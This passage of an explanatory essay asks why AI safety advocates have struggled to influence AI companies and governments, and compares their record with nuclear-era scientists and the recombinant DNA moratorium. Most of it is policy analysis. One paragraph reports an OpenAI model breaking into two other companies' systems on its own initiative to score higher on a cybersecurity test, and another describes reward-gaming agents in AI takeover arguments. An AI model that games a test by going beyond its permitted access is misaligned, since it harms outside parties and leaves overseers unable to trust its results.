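# Why AI safety advocates have struggled to influence those who hold power over AI development

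## The advocates, the decision-makers and seven explanations

AI safety advocates are people and groups who try to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence by persuading or pressing the few people who decide how companies build it. Over about two decades, they have won the attention of company founders, legislators and heads of government. Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, three leading AI developers, all said that development needs to slow down. Their companies were still competing to build more powerful models. Observers disagree about why years of warnings led to so little restraint.

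Companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence would go further and far exceed the best humans in nearly every field. Nobody has a reliable method for making such a system pursue the goals its makers intend. Advocates fear that if it pursued other goals and could outwit the people trying to correct it, humanity might lose control of its future for good, or die out.

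### Who the advocates are

Some advocates are eminent scientists. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton pioneered the neural networks behind today's AI, and Stuart Russell wrote a standard AI textbook. Others work at research groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has long been based, or at think tanks such as the Centre for the Governance of AI. Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute have supplied much of the money. PauseAI and similar groups campaign in the street. Many advocates came through effective altruism, a movement that uses quantitative reasoning to try to do the most good.

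For years most advocates preferred an inside strategy of private persuasion, expert advice, jobs and board seats. The outside strategy, which works through public opinion, protest, elections and the press, started late. A march on Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Both strategies depend on field-building, which means recruiting, training and funding people to work on AI risk, including inside government.

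There were few such people before 2023. About 400 worked full time at AI safety organisations in 2022, and about 1,100 did in 2025. Safety research also grew from a low base. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences and found that the share on safety rose from 0.5% (about 35 papers) in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

### Who can change the course of frontier AI

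Only a handful of companies train frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. The heads of these companies have the most direct power because they can decide to start, slow or stop a training run. As Huamani and Chan point out, the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked. A board can dismiss a company's head, as OpenAI's briefly did in 2023. Large investors can supply or withhold the money for computing.

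Outside the companies, legislators can pass statutes. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks they move far too slowly for this technology, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a whole day to say hello. In the United States, both the states and Congress can regulate AI, and Congress can also pass a law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. A president can act faster by executive order, but a successor can revoke the order just as fast. President Trump has argued against tighter safety rules, warning that they could give China an edge, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026).

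### Six levels of influence

"Influence" can mean anything from a polite meeting to a cancelled training run. Six levels keep these apart.

1. Access: a decision-maker listens. In February 2026 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, sat down with Senator Bernie Sanders, as Transformer reported. The conversation by itself, whatever followed, counts as access.
2. Agreement: the decision-maker accepts the concern in private. Russell told a summit held by NDTV, the Indian broadcaster, that heads of AI companies admit the risks privately while public warnings remain rare.
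3. Public statement: the decision-maker says so openly. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, Amodei among them, signed "Pacing the Frontier". The text asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. It commits no signatory to slow down now.
4. New institution: a government or company sets up a body with staff and a task. Britain's AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023, tests models but has no power to forbid one.
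5. Binding rule: a law or order compels companies to do something. President Biden's order of 2023 obliged developers to report on their largest training runs, not to train differently, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.
6. Changed conduct: a company trains, tests or releases its models differently. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that a security breach had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

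A voluntary commitment is a company promise that no law enforces, and it counts as a public statement until the company acts on it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", under a plan that includes offices, badges and company laptops (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). That promise will move up the scale when the evaluators start working with this access.

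The scale measures how far a decision-maker moved, but not who or what caused the move. OpenAI's pause belongs on the top level, but according to Altman, a breach caused it. Advocates can claim credit for a change only if there is some evidence that their work caused it.

### Seven explanations

1. The case for catastrophe was weak or unproven. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the leading arguments for an AI takeover fail to establish their conclusion.
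2. Leaders were convinced, but competition made slowing costly. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, blamed competition when companies ignored a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, and called the contest "a race to the bottom" in The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"*. Company heads often make the race argument, that slowing down alone only hands the lead to a less careful rival.
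3. Conviction led believers to build AI themselves. The essayist Ben Landau-Taylor holds that the advocates' warnings inspired OpenAI and its rivals (*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, 2025), and a former OpenAI researcher makes a related charge against safety researchers in *What just happened?*.
4. Industry organised against rules. Advocacy groups told Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, that OpenAI and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had tried to intimidate critics. Money is the other part of this explanation. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, US committees that may spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Its backers are venture capitalists and AI executives, and by spring 2026 it had reported raising more than $75 million, Transformer found.
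5. Advocates lacked political skill, staff or a public base. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's dollars unless it allies itself with organised constituencies. The commentator Anton Leicht disagrees. For Leicht the field's main assets are expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and a clumsy mass movement could ruin both.
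6. There was no visible harm. Russell said at the NDTV summit that perhaps only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would move governments to regulate.
7. Advocates disagreed on what to ask for. As late as November 2026 they were arguing over whether to ask one company to pause alone. The blogger Scott Alexander had argued against it. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replied that Alexander had attacked the weakest version, and proposed a pause that ends if no rival joins it. A week later Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, complained that sophisticated colleagues worry about over-regulation when the stakes of under-regulating are vastly larger.

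Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they predict different things. If competition was the obstacle, company heads should welcome limits that also bind their rivals. If the obstacle was the lack of visible harm, they should act soon after an accident and hardly at all before one. If the advocates' case was weak, the people who studied it most closely should be the least persuaded, and more skillful lobbying should have made little difference.

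### Is the case for catastrophe unproven?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, works from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument, which has six steps. First, by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents. Second, there will be strong incentives to build them. Third, aligned agents, which pursue what their makers intend, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. Fourth, some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people. Fifth, this problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power. Sixth, that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

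The argument relies heavily on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all seek it. Thorstad finds that this conflates three claims: that power would help agents reach their goals, that agents will therefore pursue it, and that many agents will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The argument needs the third claim, which is much stronger than the other two and does not follow from them. Thorstad has many uses for money, for example, but would not rob a bank to get it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

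Advocates reply that training can instil the wrong goals. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for having few visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, which had learned to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad answers that these were very simple systems and that language models understand what people mean. OpenAI's GPT-4o was asked whether it would give every living human tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

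Alexander Turner and colleagues also published a mathematical version in 2021. For example, an agent can shut itself down or enter one of two rooms. It values shutdown at 3, two outcomes in the left room at 2 each, two in the right room at 1 each, and everything else at 0, so it shuts down. If shutdown swaps values with any outcome in either room, the agent prefers to stay on. Most ways of shuffling the values favour staying on, because shutdown is a single outcome and the rooms contain several.

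Thorstad objects that nobody shuffles an agent's values. A person who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her did not turn out that way by luck, no matter how many crimes a reshuffled set of values would recommend. A second objection is that if the shutdown state were replaced with a huge network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep for ever, the same reasoning would imply that most agents should count sheep. Either engineers can remove the danger this way, or a clever agent would treat all the sheep-counting as one outcome, in which case the number of outcomes was never a guide to behaviour.

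These objections seriously weaken the claim that catastrophe follows from the nature of intelligent agents. They do much less to weaken the claim that companies are running a serious risk, which needs no proof of that kind, and Thorstad does not try to show that the risk is small. A chatbot's answer to a question about tumours is also weak evidence of how an agent will act when it has a task to finish. The month after the paper appeared, Axios reported that an OpenAI model had broken into the systems of two other companies, on its own initiative, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Although this was nowhere near a bid for power over humanity, a capable language model had exploited a badly specified goal, which Thorstad thought such models were much less prone to do.

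The weak case is also hard to square with advocates' struggles because, as Thorstad records, politicians acted on the worry anyway. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak convened an international summit in 2023, and California's legislature passed a safety bill in 2024. Thorstad complains that no one has supplied an argument strong enough to justify this policy interest.

### What AI experts know and believe

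If the arguments were weak, we would expect experts to have examined and rejected them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested whether experts had examined them at all. Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Respondents rated how familiar they were with eight technical terms and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI risk.

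Many did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. Some 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, and just 21% knew it fairly well or well. A third were as unfamiliar with the alignment problem. Their knowledge of ordinary machine learning was also uneven. Almost everyone knew logistic regression, a textbook method, but 43% were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a basic concept in the theory of their field.

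Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought such risks were overstated. People who knew the safety terms worried somewhat more. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. The correlation between knowing the term instrumental convergence and thinking the risks were overstated was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

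Field suggests that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The data fit that explanation, but they fit the reverse equally well, since people who already worry are the ones who read the literature. Including safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey, also strengthens the pattern. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts, three warnings about technology and a neutral news article, and found no significant effect on opinions. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey. The response rate was near 10%, and people already interested in the subject were probably more likely to answer. Field also sampled researchers, not the people who run companies or pass laws.

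### What advocates blame themselves for

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked, among other things, what big mistakes the movement had made. The counts of how many experts named each mistake are minimums, because not every topic came up in every interview. The sample was loosely chosen and included nobody from MIRI, which several interviewees criticised. Because the question covered only the movement's own errors, the answers don't measure how much competition or industry money mattered.

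The most common complaint, from nine people, was that the movement relied too much on long theoretical arguments, especially those of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that had little connection to experiments. Their complaint is close to Thorstad's criticism, though they accept the danger. Eight people called the movement too insular. Two of them regretted how quickly it had dismissed researchers in AI ethics, who study present harms such as discrimination. The gap between the two fields has lasted. By Silva's count, direct harms to society come up in 78% of the papers on ethics but in only 11% of those on safety.

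Six interviewees criticised the messaging. Four thought some voices were too extreme or too strange, while the researcher David Krueger thought advocates were too timid about saying plainly that AI might take over. Five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, which were founded partly because of worries about safety, existed at all. Three opposed campaigning for a pause in AI development, and one supported it.

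Three said the movement had dismissed public opinion and legislation for years. In McLean's summary, most advocates had considered governance a dead end and had hoped instead to solve the technical problem themselves and have whoever built the first AGI adopt the solution.

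## The atomic scientists, 1944 to 1963

Many of the scientists who tried to restrain nuclear weapons had helped to create them. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-American physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In 1939 he drafted a letter for Albert Einstein to sign, encouraging the United States to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. These scientists' belief in the danger led them to build the weapon themselves, and critics now say the same of the AI companies. By the spring of 1945 Germany was beaten, and the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, was within months of its first test.

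### Bohr and the wartime secret

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), he asked both to tell the Soviet Union, then an ally, about the atomic bomb project and to start negotiating international control of atomic energy. Bohr later explained in a letter to the United Nations, reproduced by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, that early talks among the wartime allies might have built the mutual confidence they would need on many other questions. He had few proposals for how control would work, including how to conduct inspections or what to do with existing plants.

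Roosevelt disliked disagreeing with people to their faces, and Bohr left the meeting believing it had gone well. In September Roosevelt and Churchill signed a secret agreement, now known as *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) after the British code name for the project. They rejected the idea of informing "the world" with a view to international control, although Bohr had proposed first informing one ally, the Soviet Union. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens.

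People closer to the project were calmer. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, described in *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) how Roosevelt called him in after Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice in touch with Bohr, raised worries about the post-war future. The next day Bush wrote in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that he and General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, saw little danger of Bohr being indiscreet. Spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team, were leaking the secret anyway. Bohr had gained access to Roosevelt and Churchill but won nothing further from them.

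Bush and the chemist James Conant did better than Bohr from inside the government. In September 1944 they advised Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that other countries could catch up within four years, and they suggested sharing basic science under international inspection. Stimson accepted at least the warning. In April 1945 he told Harry Truman, who had just succeeded Roosevelt, that the United States almost certainly could not keep its monopoly indefinitely (Stimson, 1945, *Memorandum discussed with the President*). Little came of this for months, because the same officials were also trying to finish a war, rebuild Europe and set up the United Nations.

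### Two reports and a petition

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up to advise on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Over lunch, its members had discussed a harmless demonstration and dropped the idea. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that they worried that the bomb might be a dud, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that the weapon would lose its shock value.

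When word reached the project's laboratory in Chicago, seven scientists under the physicist James Franck wrote a reply within days. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued mainly on strategic grounds. Secrecy could preserve the American lead for a few years at most, because scientists everywhere knew the basic facts and the Soviet Union was so large that it surely had uranium. A bigger stockpile would not bring safety either, because a rival who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first.

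The committee thought a surprise attack on Japan looked unwise whether or not an international agreement was possible. If one was possible, the attack could wreck it, since few countries would trust a nation that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it. If not, the attack would start the arms race at once, before the United States had a substantial stockpile, which would take another five or six years to build. The committee preferred to show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

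The scientists predicted that other nations would overcome the American head start in three or four years, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. From late 1945, Groves usually predicted that it would take twenty. So it is hard to blame the scientists' failure on a weak case about how long the American monopoly would last. But what historians have since learned about Stalin suggests that a demonstration of the bomb would not have led to an agreement.

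The government had other scientists to consult, and five days after Franck's committee finished, the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel gave the opposite advice. Its four members were Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They disclaimed any special competence in political or military questions, but recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it and inviting suggestions for cooperation. Officials took the panel's advice on using the bomb but neglected its advice on diplomacy, and at the Potsdam conference in July, Truman avoided telling Stalin clearly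 about the atomic programme.

In the spring of 1945, Szilard took a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, who refused to pass it to Truman. In July he turned to a petition. The covering letter to colleagues, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, compared scientists who kept quiet with Germans who had failed to protest against Nazi crimes. The petition's final text was milder than his first draft. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Even if Japan refused, they wanted him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

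Szilard's petition was dated 17 July 1945, the day after the first nuclear test. *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) traces its route through the official channels that Groves had insisted on. Szilard gave it to Compton, Compton gave it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, and Nichols gave it to Groves, who held it until August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. The army had already issued its order to bomb on 25 July.

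At Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, the petition spread quickly until the military stopped it, saying it revealed the existence of a usable bomb. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate it, saying that scientists had no business applying that kind of political pressure. Most of the project's workers could not have signed because they did not know what they were making.

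The petition never reached Truman. Szilard had to send it through Groves, the man most determined to stop it, and the law forbade going around him to the press or Congress. Faster delivery probably would not have changed much, given the advice Truman already had. The Chicago scientists were also divided. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, counted 150 votes on five options that July. Only 23 scientists chose whatever use would be most effective militarily. The largest group, 69, wanted a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, but an official could read "military demonstration" as permission to bomb a city.

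### The campaign against the May–Johnson bill

The bombing of Hiroshima made the atomic bomb's existence public. On 3 October 1945 Truman urged Congress to pass the May–Johnson bill, which the army had helped to draft. It would have given a new commission sweeping powers over atomic research. Groves, Bush and Conant testified in its favour, and Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence found it acceptable, as Atomic Archive recounts. Scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge thought the bill would leave the military in charge and stifle research with secrecy rules.

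This time the scientists lobbied without asking permission. About thirty went to Washington between October and December to talk to legislators, and others gave interviews, wrote articles and spoke on the radio. TIME's *The Guilty Men* reported that the House committee began overhauling the bill under pressure from their many protests. In November the scientists formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists. The League of Women Voters, the Congress of Industrial Organizations (a large group of trade unions) and the General Federation of Women's Clubs supported them, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

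According to the American Physical Society's history of the campaign, Truman had withdrawn his support for the bill before the end of November. The scientists had also found an ally in Brien McMahon, an ambitious new senator from Connecticut. McMahon won the chairmanship of a special Senate committee, held daily hearings, and on 20 December introduced a rival bill to put atomic energy under civilian control. Groves objected to its weak security provisions and to civilians holding the weapons.

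In February 1946, news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada nearly defeated the scientists' campaign. Truman stopped backing civilian control for a time, and Congress tightened the bill's secrecy rules. The Senate still passed the bill on 1 June, and Truman signed it on 1 August. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, credits the scientists' movement with pressing the argument that led Congress, and eventually Truman, to reject the earlier bill.

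Relatively junior scientists defeated the army in public a few months after they had failed to get a petition past it, partly because they could now speak openly and the public had seen what the bomb did. They also had a bill to oppose, with a committee, a timetable and votes to count, whereas Szilard had been trying to influence one man's decision. McMahon, their ally in Congress, could write an alternative bill and stood to gain from its success. The scientists also had some bargaining power, because the laboratories were losing staff and the government still needed physicists.

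They were also asking for less, because civilian control at home needed no Soviet consent and did not require the United States to give up any weapons. The McMahon Act was a binding rule, the fifth level on the scale, and there is good evidence that advocates helped bring it about. The act settled who would manage the bomb but did not limit how many bombs they could make, and the world's stock of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

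Zaidi and Dafoe cite the historian Barton Bernstein, who found that in 1946 American scientists put far more energy into their successful campaign for civilian control than into examining their government's plans for international control. The domestic campaign also divided the scientists and drew Republicans closer to the military, which opposed both civilian and international control.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal and Baruch plans

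International control had meanwhile become official American policy. Stimson argued for it in cabinet in September 1945, just before he retired, but some of those present came away thinking that he wanted to give the bomb to the Soviet Union. In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work on the problem. Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the second in command at the State Department, for an American proposal. The committee gave the work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. Oppenheimer taught the others the physics and drafted most of their report.

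The consultants thought inspection alone would fail, because plants that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, and an inspector would have to guess what the owner meant to do next. They proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority, rather than any nation, should own the uranium mines, the refineries and every dangerous facility. Nations could still run power stations. The Authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil.

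The plan depended on a speculative idea that Franck's committee had mentioned, which was to dilute bomb material with other isotopes so that it would still work in a reactor but not in a weapon. The consultants hoped that such "denatured" fuel would be safe to hand out, but other scientists and Groves soon pointed out that this was impractical. The consultants also left open what would happen to existing bombs.

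Truman then put Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom conservatives in Congress liked, in charge of the negotiations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. His plan would return much of the mining and refining to private industry, and he insisted on swift punishment for violators, which no country could use its Security Council veto to escape. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

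Baruch presented this to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, banning atomic weapons first, destroying existing ones within three months, and working out controls afterwards, with the veto intact. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes the next six months as a debate in name only. At the end of December the Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none. Poland abstained, and TIME's *The Inflexibles* reports Gromyko's declaration that he was taking no part in the discussion. The vote had no practical effect because the Soviet Union could veto the proposals in the Security Council.

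Some of the Soviet objections were reasonable. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, complained to Truman that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to go ahead with a deal. Inspectors would also have learned where the Soviet facilities were, which an air force would need to know to bomb them. And Soviet officials expected the United States and its allies to dominate any international authority.

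But Stalin probably wanted a bomb more than a fairer plan. He had launched a crash programme in August 1945, as the historian David Holloway notes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which examines cables from Stalin's papers. The cables show that Stalin accepted international inspection bodies in November 1946, after a Soviet scientific adviser warned that the country looked opposed to any verification. Holloway does not think Stalin was seeking agreement. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. This is only a recollection, and the Soviet record remains thin, but it matches what a Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides in October 1946, which was that his country wanted to follow its own policies without outside control.

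American support was shallow as well. Truman lost interest by the middle of 1946, and Baruch preferred no deal to further concessions, since he expected the American lead to last for decades. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined" and that better drafting, better-informed officials or a different negotiator would probably not have saved the plan. Competition best explains the failure, and Groves's mistaken twenty-year estimate contributed by making the race look easy to win. The scientists still got a long way, because a plan largely written by a physicist became, in altered form, the public position of the only nuclear power, and a new UN institution met to discuss it.

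### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI campaigners often return to this episode. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that lobbies for limits on superintelligence, concludes from it that countries resist giving up sovereignty and that agreements should make doing so politically easier. The record of 1946 suggests that security was a bigger problem than pride, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack. Negotiators in US–China talks on AI would need to find out whether inspecting data centres would create the same problem.

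Zaidi and Dafoe list many ways the comparison with AI fails. Governments owned the whole nuclear industry, so a single statute could transfer it from military to civilian control, whereas private companies build frontier AI, which already earns money throughout the economy. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what an atomic bomb does, while the worst AI risks remain theoretical. Once a country is sure it can retaliate, it gains little from more bombs, but nobody knows of a similar point at which more capable AI stops being useful.

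Some of the differences favour today's advocates. Secrecy law silenced Szilard, stopped his petition of July 1945 and gave Groves control of the argument. Bengio, Hinton and Russell have been free to warn anyone, so secrecy law does not explain the limited influence of AI safety advocates.

### The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1950

Lilienthal became the first chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that the McMahon Act created. Some of the campaign's veterans were soon disappointed. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the commission, quotes a furious 1948 letter from Louis Ridenour, a scientist who had worked to pass the McMahon bill. Ridenour accused the commission of avoiding anything "unpalatable to ultraconservative members of the Congress or of the armed forces".

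After the Soviet test of August 1949, Teller and Lawrence wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired. On 30 October the eight members present unanimously advised against the programme. They doubted that anyone knew how to make the weapon work, and they thought the effort would take resources from ordinary atomic bombs. Six of them, including Conant and Oppenheimer, thought the United States should never build it, because a weapon with no upper limit on its power could become an instrument of genocide.

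Fermi and Isidor Rabi agreed about the morality but made the offer conditional, suggesting that other nations be invited to pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb. They argued that even without inspectors, the United States would probably detect a test by any country that cheated, and could retaliate with the atomic bombs it already had. Their proposal directly answered the race argument because it did not require trusting Moscow.

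Three of the five commissioners, including Lilienthal, also opposed a crash programme. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the hydrogen bomb, and so did McMahon, the scientists' old ally. He now led the congressional committee on atomic energy and wrote to Truman at length to argue for the bomb. On 31 January 1950 Truman met his three senior advisers on the question for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build it, his advisers said they could, and he ordered the work to continue. The United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952.

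Oppenheimer's committee had far more access to policymakers than Szilard had, and it persuaded most of the agency it advised, but it had little effect on the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. It made its case in a classified report, so public groups such as the League of Women Voters could not take up the cause, and there was no bill for Congress to amend. In 1954 the government revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance, and his opposition to the bomb was among the charges.

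### Fallout and the test ban

A hydrogen bomb also gave opponents of nuclear weapons their first example of widely felt harm in peacetime. On 1 March 1954 an American test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific was far more powerful than its designers had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on Marshall Islanders and on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One of the crew died that September. Within weeks of the test, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing.

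The United States and the Soviet Union spent years trading proposals. *Negotiations and Propaganda, 1954–1964* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965) summarises the 1955 exchange as a Soviet initiative and an American "reservation". Meanwhile, scientists could measure fallout in children's bodies, which everyone understood. Nuclear explosions scatter strontium-90, which behaves chemically like calcium. It falls on grass, passes through cows into milk, and settles in children's bones and teeth. From 1958, a group of scientists and other citizens in St. Louis, Missouri, collected thousands of baby teeth, and in 1961 they reported in the journal *Science* that strontium levels had risen in children born as testing increased. The chemist Linus Pauling gathered more than 9,000 scientists' signatures calling for an end to tests.

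The nuclear powers stopped testing in late 1958, then resumed in 1961. Negotiations for a complete ban stalled over inspection, as the 1946 talks had. Seismologists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and the Soviet Union would accept only a few inspections. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both sides wanted an agreement. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which outlawed tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The three countries moved their tests underground. The treaty reached the top two levels of the scale because it was a binding rule and it changed conduct.

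It is hard to say how much of this the scientists and the alarmed parents caused. President Kennedy used their argument, speaking on television that July of children with cancer in their bones. The treaty banned the tests that produced most of the fallout, which suggests that public alarm mattered. But each side could also detect those tests from outside the other's territory, so the same terms would have suited negotiators who cared only about verification. The treaty probably needed both public alarm and a means of verification. Measurements of a spreading physical harm later helped bring about the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as well. AI has no equivalent of the strontium-90 level in children's teeth, a single number that rose everywhere with each new test.

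France and China did not sign the treaty, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Public pressure for a complete ban faded once fallout was no longer in the news, and the United States conducted more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it.

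## Recombinant DNA and the ozone layer: two warnings that led to limits

In the 1970s two groups of scientists warned about dangers that nobody had yet observed, and both warnings led to limits. In July 1974 leading molecular biologists asked colleagues worldwide to put off some of their experiments, and two years later the US government issued safety rules for the whole field. In June 1974 two chemists published a theory that the gas in spray cans would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, and in 1987 governments agreed to halve its production. Neither group was asking a country to give up a weapon, so neither faced the security problem that had defeated the Baruch plan.

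### The moratorium of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. They use enzymes that cut the molecule at particular points and leave ends that stick to each other. A bacterium that takes in the combined DNA copies it every time it divides, and may also make the proteins the new genes code for.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He then planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, the microbiologist Robert Pollack heard of the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz and telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and then postponed the *E. coli* step.

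Two years later the technique had become much easier. At a conference on nucleic acids in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described how a new enzyme could splice DNA from different sources. Two younger researchers asked for a discussion of the hazards, and the next morning the attendees who remained voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. In the letter, the conference chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), warned that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and asked for a committee to study the problem. The academy gave the job to Berg.

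Berg's committee met for one day in April 1974. In July, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

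The eleven signatories admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". They included Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had just done some of the first such experiments, and James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA. Many scientists resented the letter, but according to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995), everyone obeyed it.

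### Asilomar, February 1975

The promised meeting took place at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants from the United States and abroad, 21 of them journalists. Attendance was by invitation, and the journalists had to hold their stories until the meeting ended.

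The scientists spent much of the first three days discussing science. When one working group proposed a long list of restrictions, Watson called for the moratorium to end without any, and Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked what had changed in six months. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, argued for an idea that offered something to both camps. Researchers could use bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and this "biological containment" would back up the locks, hoods and filters.

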